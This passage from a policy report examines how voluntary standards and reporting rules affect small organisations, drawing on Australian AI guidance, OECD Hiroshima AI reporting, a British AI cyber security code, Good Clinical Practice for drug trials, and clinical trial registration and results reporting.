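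In October 2025, thirteen months after the ten guardrails were released, the government's National AI Centre replaced them with six practices called the Guidance for AI Adoption. The Gradient Institute, which the centre had hired in July to help write the guidance, reported in its *Impact Report 2025* that small and medium-sized businesses had been looking for usable advice on deploying AI safely but often had to improvise. Later surveys of small businesses in the centre's *AI adoption insights* still pointed to a need for practical guidance and proportionate safeguards.

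Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* describes the new text as more prescriptive, which should help firms that have no specialist to interpret general principles. But the quick replacement meant that firms that had organised their procedures around the ten guardrails had to work out how the guardrails matched the six practices. A small firm may have nobody free to keep up with such revisions.

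### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a voluntary reporting form for the code in February 2025. The OECD asks mostly open-ended questions, including how an organisation shares information about incidents and whether it uses international technical standards to manage risk.

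OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses 20 of the first reports, though OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a first-round total of 25. The organisations that volunteered included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as small advisory and research bodies. They are unlikely to be typical of AI developers, since a firm with nothing to report has little reason to take part.

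OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and informed clients directly in their contracts, according to MLex's summary of the findings, *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). These differences may partly reflect the firms' different products. A firm that sells a translation tool to hospitals has good reason to tell them how often the tool makes mistakes, and less reason to publish an analysis of biological weapons. But outsiders cannot read its contracts, so the firm will look less transparent than a company that publishes the same information.

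The reports are also hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the flexible format allowed many kinds of organisation to take part but left its purpose and audience unclear. The submissions it lists include a 10-page report from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese firm, and a 23-page one from Amazon. Length does not show which company manages risk better, and participants strongly objected to any ranking, which they thought would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Without comparisons, a careful small developer gets little commercial advantage from reporting.

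In May 2026, the OECD launched a shorter version of the Hiroshima AI reporting form, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized enterprises (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that completing the form takes three to four hours. Gathering the information may take much longer, and the safety work itself does, but few firms could claim to lack the resources to fill in the form. By the launch, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it.

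The next review, which covers reports submitted by 1 September 2026, could help show whether the old form kept small firms away. If many more of them take part, lack of capacity was probably part of the problem. However, the OECD also began to invite reports from a wider range of organisations, including companies that deploy AI without developing it. Any rise in small participants could be due to that change instead.

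### The British guide for small firms

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept its voluntary code on the cyber security of AI general and published a separate guide to carrying it out, written particularly for small and medium-sized enterprises. The code deals with protecting AI systems from attack, for instance by listing all the components a system depends on and planning how to recover from an incident. It does not cover most of the harm an AI system might do when nobody has attacked it.

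The code assigns duties by role. Developers, including firms that adapt someone else's model, have to document how they built a system and where its training data came from. Firms that operate a system have other duties, and a company that does both has both sets. The code therefore separates developers from operators more clearly than the ISO standard, which has a single set of requirements.

DSIT consulted on a draft voluntary code on AI cyber security between May and August 2024. Its *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of those who answered the question about DSIT's plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 80% supported it. Support for each of the draft's twelve principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

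Respondents were much less satisfied with the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered that question, 45% thought the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 32% did not, and 23% did not know. DSIT described the 45% as a majority, but it was only a plurality. Even among those who answered yes and added comments, the most common request was for more detail or guidance. Some respondents also doubted whether firms could find people with the necessary skills.

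DSIT did not want to make the code prescriptive, so it hired the technology company Kainos to write the guide, which officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed. It also moved some of the draft's detailed provisions into the guide. A small firm therefore gets concrete steps without having to treat each one as a requirement, but it has to read two documents. The guide can replace some of the expertise a firm lacks, but the firm still needs an engineer to do the work.

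The consultation does not measure the guide's effect, because DSIT published the results alongside the guide. It shows what respondents wanted from a draft, which may differ from what a busy firm later does. A fairly simple test would be to offer the guide with a few hours of free advice to randomly chosen small developers and compare their security with that of others after six months. If the guide worked only when advice came with it, the main obstacle would be a lack of skilled people rather than a lack of written instructions.

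### Customers, public buyers and insurers

A certificate may be worth its cost to a small firm if customers ask for one. A supplier to banks, for example, might otherwise have to answer a long questionnaire from each bank. According to the OECD, some of the Hiroshima participants submitted reports partly to reassure clients. In the Australian survey, 40% of organisations with a standard or guideline in place believed that it had improved customers' trust and satisfaction, but Fifth Quadrant did not ask the customers.

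Governments can apply the same pressure through procurement. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists procurement rules as one way a government can influence companies without a direct mandate, and reports that AI bills in American states have added new procurement rules. But requiring a certificate could exclude small suppliers that cannot afford one. A public buyer could avoid some of this by accepting test results or a self-assessment for low-risk contracts.

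If insurers required certification for cover, small firms whose clients insist on insurance would have a strong incentive to get certified. But to set a sensible discount for certified firms, an insurer needs to know whether they cause fewer losses, and AI products have not been on the market for long. Phillip Dawson, who wrote the interoperability report with Faveri and Shank, has a commercial interest in the growth of this market because he works for Armilla AI, which assesses and insures AI systems. The report declares no conflicts of interest.

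All three kinds of pressure depend on customers and insurers knowing what to ask for. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and argue that firms are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. A large supplier can afford to meet the different standards its customers prefer, while a small one may have to choose one and lose contracts with customers who prefer others. Such pressure also barely affects a developer that gives its models away, since users don't sign a contract to download them.

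### Whether standards reward paperwork

Critics object that a management standard rewards a firm for writing policies, whether or not its products become safer. Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey gives this objection some support. Of the 70 organisations in the lowest band, 81% claimed to have a standard or guideline, yet on average they had implemented only four or five of the 45 practices. Those standards and guidelines include ones the organisations wrote themselves, which may have been very short.

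Organisations were also more confident than their practices justified. In the same survey, 58% gave themselves at least eight out of ten for ensuring that people could control or override their AI, but only 23% had introduced specific oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. The two questions differ somewhat, since a firm with a simple chatbot may not need such measures.

Fifth Quadrant later reported on nearly 250 organisations that had used its online self-assessment tool. It concluded that they had committees and strategies but few safeguards that operate after a system goes live. Their average score was 44, against 43 in the survey. Fifth Quadrant took this to mean that both gave a fair picture of the country, but the answers on individual practices differed a great deal.

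| Practice | Survey of 418 | Self-assessment of nearly 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged leadership on responsible AI | 28% | 53% |
| Reviewed global best practice | 27% | 46% |
| Set up a risk or governance committee | 33% | 45% |
| Reviewed training data and algorithms for bias | 41% | 32% |
| Introduced oversight for autonomous systems | 23% | 17% |

In the survey, Fifth Quadrant had found nearly the opposite, that organisations were better at technical documentation than at governance. The self-assessment covered people who chose to use a responsible AI tool, while the survey drew on an online panel. Neither sample is a reliable guide to whether Australian firms are better at governance or technical documentation, but in both, few organisations had oversight measures for autonomous systems.

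Several Hiroshima participants told the OECD that preparing their reports had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. These benefits are probably smaller for ten people sharing an office than for a company with thousands of employees.

Organisations also seem to test their AI systems more where the risks are greater. Fifth Quadrant counted how many of ten higher-risk uses each organisation had, such as AI in recruitment or AI that changes prices for individual customers. Among organisations with six or more, 49% reported testing their systems regularly and rigorously, compared with 25% of those with fewer than two. Some of the difference may come from respondents who tick many boxes on every list. Even so, about half of the organisations with six or more higher-risk uses did not report such testing.

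## Good Clinical Practice and non-commercial drug trials

AI management standards are too new to show how one set of rules affects large and small organisations over decades. Drug trials have had such rules since 1996, when regulators and drug companies agreed the E6 guideline on Good Clinical Practice (GCP). Universities and charities also use it for non-commercial trials, in which they test drugs they do not plan to sell.

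### What E6 asks of a trial

E6 is a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which agrees on technical requirements for new medicines. *Clinical Research in Resource-Limited Settings* traces the guideline to the thalidomide disaster of the 1960s, after which countries tightened their rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had to reject trial data from countries whose ethical and safety standards differed from its own. Regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States worked with drug industry experts on a common text. ICH intended it to make it easier for the three regions to accept each other's data.

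Under E6, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for a trial) and the investigators who run it at each hospital have to:

- get informed consent from every participant, with a leaflet that covers 20 separate elements
- use staff with suitable education, training and experience, and list everyone with significant duties in the trial
- record and report safety problems, and have investigators review reports of unexpected serious reactions, including those from other sites
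- have monitors check source documents, such as hospital notes
- keep detailed records for inspectors.

### How guidance became a requirement

Several Asian countries soon wrote guidelines based on E6. *The importance of Good Clinical Practice guidelines* dates Singapore's to 1998, China's and Malaysia's to 1999, Thailand's to 2000 and Indonesia's to 2001. Malaysia wrote its guidelines because drug companies increasingly wanted to run trials there.

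Britain's drug regulator still had no legal basis for compulsory GCP inspections in 1999. The regulator, the Medicines Control Agency (1999), wrote in a letter that August that it expected a draft European directive to provide one. The EU adopted this Clinical Trials Directive in 2001, and member states had to apply it from 1 May 2004, though some were up to two years late.

*The Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006) explains that sponsors now needed an ethical review and permission from the national regulator before enrolling anyone. They also had to make trial drugs to manufacturing standards, follow the principles of GCP, and report the trial's results and any changes to the trial. The directive made no substantial distinction between commercial and independent trials, according to *Time Spent for Activation of Non-Profit Studies in Oncology in Italy*.

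The directive made the principles of GCP binding, but full compliance with E6 is not a legal requirement in the EU, the United States or Australia (Symons, Webb and Zalcberg, *Putting the “good” into Good Clinical Practice*, 2021). Many researchers still feel bound by its details. Most participants at a workshop held by the Academy of Medical Sciences, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation said that sponsors and inspectors obliged them to follow the guideline closely.

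According to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Exploring Good Clinical Practice guidance in clinical trials*, the Gates Foundation and the US National Institutes of Health often require E6 for every trial they fund, including types that ICH never meant it to cover. Researchers in Vietnam and Rwanda told the workshop that their sponsors and funders required E6.

### The case against a text written for drug companies

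David Grimes and colleagues called E6 a "bronze standard" in the Lancet in 2005. Symons and colleagues cite their article for the complaint that ICH wrote the text by informal consensus, without basing it on evidence or involving more than a few, if any, academic researchers, funders or patients. Lang, Cheah and White called for "sensible global guidelines" in *Clinical research* (2011), published in the same journal. McMahon and colleagues argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* (2009) that the European rules clearly existed to benefit or regulate the drug industry, and that a fall in non-commercial trials was inevitable.

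The authorship matters because commercial and university trials often have different purposes. A company with an unapproved drug must convince a regulator that the drug works and its side effects are acceptable. A university might compare two drugs that doctors have prescribed for twenty years. Recording every minor side effect could protect patients in the company's trial, but would probably teach the university very little. The university also has no future sales to pay for the extra work.

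Parts of E6 are poorly suited to trials outside hospitals. One workshop participant described a trial in Pakistan that tested whether educating government health workers could reduce newborn deaths. The researchers assigned whole communities to the programme or to the comparison group, so they could not get consent from every individual. During an Ebola outbreak, patients may be unconscious, and the site may lack qualified staff, electricity or an internet connection. The version of E6 then in force also did not cover some of the main risks in these settings, such as staff failing to keep biological samples refrigerated in a hot climate.

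Workshop participants also heard about a survey of more than 5,000 researchers in low- and middle-income countries, who overwhelmingly said that they could not run a vaccine trial because it was too difficult and expensive. The survey is weak evidence against E6 itself, since a vaccine trial would be expensive under any rules.

Defenders reply that E6 is the only trial standard that countries around the world accept. In *Stakeholders' views on the most and least helpful aspects*, participants valued it particularly where national law was limited. They also liked its templates and checklists, which can save a small team from writing its own. Trial teams interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa also found GCP helpful, despite its origins in the global North and the paperwork, but did not want regulators to apply it overcautiously.

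It is harder to establish whether E6 improves trials. *Promoting good health research practice in low- and middle-income countries* credits it with raising their quality, while *Defining clinical trial quality from the perspective of resource-limited settings* describes the link as unclear. A good test would compare similar trials run with and without E6, but sponsors who need a regulator's approval would be reluctant to run trials without E6.

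The two sides partly agree. The critics at the workshop broadly accepted the principles of E6, credited it with building confidence in trial data, and opposed separate standards for different research settings. Many preferred a decision tree that would help researchers work out what their trial needed, based on its type, setting and risk. The EU's code for AI models differs in part, since some of its concessions depend on company size.

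### What the directive cost British cancer trials

Because the directive changed the law on a known date, researchers could ask trial units how their costs had changed. Julie Hearn and Richard Sullivan of the charity Cancer Research UK did this in a study published in 2007. PharmaTimes' *EU Directive weighs heavily on UK academic cancer trials* describes the eight organisations they studied: six accredited trial units, a Welsh trials network and Cancer Research UK's own drug development office. Hearn and Sullivan sent each a questionnaire, interviewed its senior staff in person and collected detailed cost data.

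They concluded that the directive had doubled the cost of running non-commercial cancer trials in Britain and delayed their start. At twice the cost, a charity with a fixed budget can fund only half as many trials of the same size. Units were also unable or unwilling to open trials at centres abroad, because member states interpreted the directive differently.

Even the units' experienced staff worried that they might be misreading the rules, and they complained that there was no central guidance. Some of the extra cost therefore came from uncertainty about what the law required.

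Eight organisations are a small sample, and both they and Cancer Research UK, which helps pay for such trials, had an interest in lighter rules. The finding that costs doubled also depends on comparing costs before and after the directive, without a comparison group of unaffected trials. Still, all eight reported that trials had become much more expensive and harder to run.

### What happened to the number of trials

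The EU paid for a wider study, ICREL, which compared 2003 with 2007. Researchers led by the European Forum for Good Clinical Practice surveyed regulators, ethics committees, companies and non-commercial sponsors across Europe. Their report, *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (2009), found that, according to the regulators, applications from companies rose by 11% and those from non-commercial sponsors fell by 25%. The fall was not statistically significant. Some countries had large losses, while others had gains.

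The companies in the survey ran about 30% more trials in 2007 than in 2003, but large and medium-sized companies accounted for the increase. Small companies ran no more trials than before, and they needed more staff because the trials had become more complex. They had the same commercial motive as their larger competitors, which suggests that limited capacity held them back.

Regulators took 49 days on average to decide on an application in 2007, less than before the directive and within the 60-day limit, but companies reported that approval took about 30% longer. Both could be right, since the companies counted the whole approval process, including later amendments to a trial. Non-commercial sponsors also reported a significantly longer wait before the first patient could enter a trial.

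ICREL had poor data on the groups it most needed to study. Non-commercial sponsors ranged from large research organisations to small teams, and many could not supply the figures. Groups that had stopped running trials were probably even less likely to answer. The survey also could not establish whether the directive had made patients safer, which was one of the directive's main purposes.

A second study, *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012), used regulators' counts of applications in six large countries from 2001 to 2009. It compared the average yearly count in the three years before each country changed its law with that in the three years after.

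| Country | Non-commercial applications a year | Change | Commercial applications a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 592 to 256 | −57% | 656 to 576 | −12% |
| France | 310 to 247 | −20% | 885 to 727 | −18% |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | −20% | 446 to 556 | +25% |
| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | −16% | 405 to 351 | −13% |
| Germany | 197 to 259 | +31% | 1,300 to 1,170 | −10% |
| Italy | 153 to 260 | +70% | 433 to 479 | +11% |

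Hartmann concluded that non-commercial sponsors were more sensitive to the change than companies. The table supports this for Britain, but in France and the Netherlands the two groups declined by nearly the same proportion. Germany's non-commercial increase may be partly due to how studies were counted, because some low-risk studies did not have to be reported to the regulator before August 2004. The earlier German figures also appear to be estimates.

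The British fall is close to what a doubling of costs would produce if budgets stayed the same, though the match may be a coincidence because Hearn and Sullivan studied only cancer trials. The decline also began before the directive took effect. Hartmann partly blames national problems, including extra committees inside the health service, confusion over changes to ethical review, and disagreements about who was liable if a trial went wrong.

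Italy applied the same directive, but its government recognised non-commercial sponsors in law, helped with the cost of trial drugs and waived their fees for ethics committees and the regulator. A 5% levy on drug companies' promotional budgets paid for independent research. In 2009, the government set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions then limited the number of trials their staff could start, and non-commercial applications fell after eight years of growth.

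The Italian figures suggest that resources can outweigh the burden of a rule. They do not show that the burden was small, because the new funding would probably have increased the number of trials even without the directive.

ICREL and Hartmann agree that non-commercial research suffered more than commercial research overall, and that results varied by country. Their totals are harder to reconcile with other figures because both counted applications rather than trials. A trial in ten countries produced ten applications, and the European Commission estimated that the quarter of trials that ran in more than one country accounted for about 60% of all applications. The EU's database, which counts each trial once, recorded 3,969 new trials in 2005, 5,028 in 2007 and 4,193 in 2010. ICREL's comparison ended in 2007, a high year, and so missed the decline that followed. Hartmann also quotes ICREL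 totals that rose 17%, from 8,022 to 9,363 applications, alongside ICREL's estimate of a 1.5% increase, and does not explain the difference.

Neither study had a comparison group within Europe that was not subject to the directive. Hartmann found that applications grew by about 7% a year in the United States and 8% in Canada, so a worldwide decline cannot explain Europe's losses. Growth in Asia may explain some of those losses, since companies were moving trials to cheaper countries anyway.

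The directive did not achieve much harmonisation either. A group of research organisations complained in SIOPE's *Joint statement on EU CTD* (2013) that member states still interpreted the directive inconsistently, making multinational trials increasingly difficult.

### Why sponsors do more than the guideline requires

Over-compliance means doing more than a rule requires, usually for fear that an inspector or regulator will object. This can be reasonable for a large company. Suppose an extra check reduces the chance that a regulator will reject a trial's data by one in 10,000. Symons and colleagues put the cost of developing a drug at over $2 billion. If a rejection wasted all of that money, the check would be worth about $200,000 to the company. For a university trial with a budget of $1 million, the same check would be worth $100.

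Vague wording in E6 makes the problem worse. Investigators have to list everyone with "significant trial-related duties", but ICH did not define the phrase. Some sponsors therefore want almost anyone involved in a patient's care to sign the list, including outside optometrists and radiologists. Each signature can lead to requests for a CV, training records and a financial disclosure. Sponsors often demand GCP training for anyone who has contact with a trial patient, although British regulators accept that some staff need only a written summary of the relevant rules.

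Inspectors can encourage this by checking what is easiest to check. Participants at the Academy of Medical Sciences workshop said that inspectors looked for GCP training certificates without asking whether staff were qualified for their laboratory work, and for signatures on consent forms without asking whether the consent was genuine. A team that wants to pass an inspection has a reason to spend time on certificates, even if better laboratory training would benefit its patients more.

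Large companies also pay for over-compliance, but they have regulatory staff who can judge when a step is unnecessary and defend that decision to an inspector. A university team without such specialists may find it safer to copy everything a company does, or may have no choice. *Clinical Trials Have Gone Global* (Lang and Siribaddana, 2012) reports from experience in developing countries that outside sponsors and their contractors were often overzealous in interpreting trial guidelines and applied the same approach to every trial.

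Some well-resourced academic teams have resisted following GCP to the letter. The Oxford team running the RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments said it followed GCP's principles instead. Its leaders had the expertise to defend that choice, but a small hospital might not.

Most of this evidence comes from the experience of researchers who want simpler rules. It explains how over-compliance happens, but does not measure how much E6, national law and caution each add to a trial's cost. The reports of anxious staff in the British cancer units suggest that caution accounted for at least some of the cost.

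### The 2025 revision

ICH first revised E6 in 2016, encouraging sponsors to concentrate monitoring on the greatest risks. Many academics thought the changes were inadequate. MoreTrials' *Problems with ICH-GCP* describes a letter in which 119 trialists in 22 countries, supported by five research organisations, strongly criticised the proposed text.

ICH finalised the next version, *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)*, on 6 January 2025. It took effect in the EU on 23 July (Kim and Livornese, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, 2025). ICH planned a separate annex for trials run in everyday medical care or partly away from a central site, both common types of academic trial.

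The E6 (R3) revision of the Good Clinical Practice guideline emphasises proportionality, meaning that the effort put into a safeguard should match the risk to patients and to the reliability of the results. Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Summary of Key Changes in the ICH E6 (R3) Guidelines* (2025) also describes a stronger focus on "quality by design", in which researchers identify the most serious errors before a trial starts and plan how to prevent them. A team comparing two familiar drugs might check every death and every random assignment to treatment, but only a sample of routine blood pressure readings.

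Proportionality could help small teams most, because it gives them a reason to drop work of little value. But deciding what is proportionate takes expertise, and a team with no regulatory specialist might prefer a long checklist to a principle it has to interpret and defend. Health Canada presents the new version's flexibility as a way to support more varied kinds of trial. Its success will depend partly on whether inspectors accept researchers' choices.

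The 2016 revision is a reason for caution. Five years later, Symons and colleagues found that sponsors still widely checked trial data against hospital records in detail, despite strong evidence that this had a negligible effect on data quality. They also reported that people in the field treated even the smallest departure from E6 as inappropriate. They recommended top-down training and clearer reassurance from regulators that a proportionate approach would not jeopardise drug approval.

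European law had already moved in this direction. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2012) set out the case for replacing the 2001 directive. The regulation the EU adopted in 2014 requires fewer elements in consent documents than E6 did, and sponsors no longer have to send investigators every individual report of an unexpected serious reaction.

It is too early to tell how much the 2025 text has changed practice, partly because trials take years to plan, run and publish. *Implementation of good clinical practice in clinical research*, a 2026 study of a trial with limited resources, still describes work under the 2016 version. A useful measure would be the staff hours comparable trials spend on monitoring and paperwork before and after the revision. If those hours fell at large companies but not at universities, the revision would have mainly helped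 organisations that already had the staff to use its flexibility.

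## Registering clinical trials and reporting their results

Researchers should list a trial on a public registry before it starts and post its results there after it ends. Anyone can look up whether they did, whereas outsiders can rarely tell how closely a research team follows Good Clinical Practice. Journal editors made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and registrations rose sharply within months. Governments also required researchers to report results, but for years they hardly enforced the rule, and the results of many trials went unreported.

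### The journal editors' policy

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, would no longer consider unregistered trials for publication. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* explained that researchers and journals preferred trials with clear, positive results, and that sponsors had financial reasons to hide the others. If every trial were publicly listed from the start, doctors could at least find out that an unpublished one existed.

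Any trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to be on a registry before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The editors exempted early trials that mainly examine a drug's toxicity or how the body processes it. They accepted any registry that was free, searchable, open to everyone and run by a nonprofit body that checked the entries. They knew of only one such registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which belongs to the US National Library of Medicine.

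The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors. They replied that greater public trust in research would make up for these drawbacks.

In May 2005 the editors adopted a World Health Organization list of 20 registration items, such as the name of the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) warned that the journals would reject a registration with empty or meaningless fields. Some drug companies had been entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, even though American law required the name.

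### Registrations before and after the deadline

Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked at the library that runs ClinicalTrials.gov, compared the registry before and after the September deadline (*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, 2005). The number of registered studies rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, between 20 May and 11 October. Most of these were interventional trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment.

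| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1 times |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3 times |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 17.7 times |

The number of organisations using the registry almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969. Many were small users, and a lack of specialist staff evidently did not stop them from registering studies. Between the two dates, 1,167 universities, foundations and similar bodies registered 5,307 studies, fewer than five each on average.

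Companies also registered trials that the law did not cover. A 1997 US law already required them to register some trials of treatments for serious conditions, but only trials that needed the FDA's permission to test a drug. Company registrations of trials that did not need this permission rose from 77 to 1,348, and registrations of trials that did need it rose from 2,010 to 3,516. The law may already have applied to some of the additional trials in the second group, in which case the editors' policy led companies to obey a law they had been neglecting.

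Zarin and colleagues could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knew how many trials existed. Part of the increase was also a one-off backlog of trials already under way. Other pressures were building too, including a bill in Congress and public anger over undisclosed safety problems with the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil. But weekly registrations spiked around 13 September, the editors' deadline, and it is hard to explain that timing any other way. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin says the scandals made the public understand why registries mattered, but that the "avalanche" began only with the editors' announcement.

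The quality of the entries improved less evenly. In May, every entry that used a vague term instead of the drug's name came from Merck, GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer or Lilly. Merck did this in 91% of its drug trials in May but less than 1% by October, when GlaxoSmithKline still did it in 21% and Pfizer in 11%. The other 571 companies on the registry in October always gave a name or serial number. The companies that used vague terms were some of the largest drug companies in the world, so they were protecting commercial secrets, not having trouble completing the form.

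Companies differed just as much in how often they stated a trial's main outcome, which the registry treated as optional but the editors required. Pfizer filled in this field for 221 of the 224 trials it registered in the period, and Novartis for 8 of 239. Among 657 entries from the ten largest companies, only 31% gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it.

### Why researchers complied so quickly

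The editors controlled access to the journals where most researchers hoped to publish. In *A Question of Quality*, Ganguli described publication as a powerful incentive to fill out paperwork. The sharp rise among universities fits this, since academic careers depend on publications. Drug companies have a similar but weaker motive, because doctors read these journals.

The penalty was also severe compared with the effort of registering. If an entry takes one day, even a team with a single trial can spare the time. A team that skipped it could lose the chance to publish several years of work in a leading journal, and could not repair the mistake later because registration had to come before the first patient enrolled.

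The editors acted together, so authors could not take an unregistered trial from one member journal to another. Other journals soon adopted the policy too, which left fewer places to publish one. Checking registration took little effort, since an editor only had to look up a number on a website. Verifying a company's promise to test an AI model carefully would take far more work.

### When a journal asks but does not check

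A journal's control over publication isn't enough to enforce a reporting standard if the journal never rejects papers that ignore it. The ARRIVE guidelines of 2010 list what researchers should report about animal experiments, such as how they chose the number of animals and whether they randomly assigned them to groups. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting barely improved. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) describe the IICARus trial, which tested whether asking authors for a completed checklist would improve reporting.

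The journal PLOS ONE randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research that it received between March and June 2015. It handled half of them as usual. For the other half, it told authors that their paper could not proceed without a checklist giving the page where they had dealt with each item. If no checklist came, the journal asked once more and then let the paper proceed without one. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment.

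The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one on 38 points derived from the guidelines, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Outcome | Usual handling (340 papers) | Checklist requested (332 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that met every point | 0 | 0 |
| Median share of points met | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Described the animals' living conditions | 52.1% | 74.1% |
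| Reported a sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

The description of the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, was the only one of the 38 points that improved significantly. It is also one of the easiest to add to a finished paper. Researchers who did not assign their animals at random cannot fix that at the writing stage, though they can say so in the paper.

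Of the 332 papers in the checklist group, 301 (over 90%) came with the completed checklist the journal had asked for. A journal that counted only checklists would have reported excellent compliance, even though most of these papers were much like those outside the group.

Requiring a paper to meet all 38 points is a very strict test, and Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect only fairly large improvements on single points. Even so, a rise of less than three percentage points in the median is small. Compliance did not differ by the authors' country, which is weak evidence that lack of money was not the main obstacle, although many countries contributed only a few papers.

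The trial did not include a group whose checklists an editor verified, so it cannot prove that checking would have worked. Weaker evidence suggests that it does. Hair and colleagues cite a study of ten Nature journals that began requiring a checklist when authors first revised their papers. Reporting improved more at those journals than at comparable ones. They also cite research in which checking papers against guidelines during peer review improved the papers. Without such checks, authors can fill in a checklist carelessly. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined three published checklists and found claims that did not match the papers.

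That audit covered 250 studies from 2018. Only 18 claimed to follow ARRIVE, and none of the 18 came close to full compliance.

### The duty to report results

Doctors can learn from a registry that a trial exists, but they also need to know what it found. In 2012, the European Commission issued a guideline telling sponsors to post the results of drug trials on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of completion. The guideline covered trials going back to 2004, and software delays pushed the final deadline for the older ones to 21 December 2016. Sponsors faced no formal sanctions for missing it.

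The United States passed a law on reporting trial results in 2007 but did not clarify which trials it covered until it issued a rule in 2016. The FDA could then fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial whose results were late.

Researchers at Oxford checked both systems. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, downloaded the whole EU register in January 2018. They merged each country's separate entry for the same trial, and left out most early-stage trials and any that had finished too recently for results to be due. They then checked whether the register contained results for the remaining 7,274 trials. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked whether 4,209 American trials had reported results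 as of September 2019, and whether they had done so on time. They left out trials with official permission to report late.

| Measure | EU, January 2018 | US, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with results due | 7,274 | 4,209 |
| Results posted, however late | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| Results posted within a year | not measured | 40.9% |
| Odds ratio for posting, companies against non-commercial sponsors | 23.2 | 1.6 |
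| Odds ratio for posting, sponsors with the most trials against those with the fewest | 18.4 | 17.1 |

In the EU, companies posted results for 68.1% of their trials and non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%, so companies were about six times as likely to report. The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds, which are the share of trials that reported divided by the share that did not. The odds were about 2.1 for companies and 0.12 for non-commercial sponsors, a ratio of roughly 17. Adjusting for the number of trials a sponsor runs and other differences raises the odds ratio to 23.2, but this does not mean that companies were 23 times as likely to report.

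The American odds ratios in the table are for reporting at any time. For reporting within the legal deadline, the odds ratio was 3.1 for companies and 11.8 for the sponsors with the most trials.

Both studies depend on the data sponsors enter. In the EU register, 29.4% of the trials sponsors had marked as finished had no completion date, so Goldacre and colleagues had to exclude them. Only 22% of the undated trials that were otherwise eligible had results, so the true EU compliance rate was probably lower than 49.5%.

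### Why sponsors with more trials report more often

Goldacre and colleagues divided the trials into four groups by how many trials their sponsor had on the register. Sponsors with one to ten trials posted 18.4% of their results, while those with at least 274 posted 77.9%. The register had been running for about 14 years, so a sponsor with 274 trials had averaged about 20 new trials a year, and a sponsor with ten had averaged fewer than one.

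Suppose an experienced employee needs 40 hours to post one set of results. A sponsor that posts 20 sets a year would need 800 hours of work, about half a full-time job, so it can employ a specialist who knows the software and tracks deadlines. A sponsor with less than one trial a year has to give the task to someone who has never done it before and may forget how before the next one.

The gap between large and small sponsors was nearly the same in Europe and the United States, although the gap between companies and non-commercial sponsors was much smaller in the United States. Experience and staff are therefore a more convincing explanation than anything peculiar to European universities.

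Specialists don't fully explain the differences in reporting rates, however. Goldacre and colleagues found that among sponsors with more than 50 trials on the EU register, those with the lowest reporting rates were mostly universities. A university with 50 trials over 14 years would need about 140 hours a year to post its results, again assuming 40 hours for each trial. Most universities could find that time. The US government, which has ample resources, posted only 31.4% of its own trials' results on time, the lowest rate of any type of sponsor.

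Many researchers had also already written up their findings. Goldacre and colleagues looked for results from 100 randomly chosen trials that had none on the EU register, and found results for 46 of them in journals. Those teams had the data and expertise to report on the register too, but they had less reason to, because a registry entry does much less for a researcher's career than a journal article.

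### Reputation, fines and ignorance of the rule

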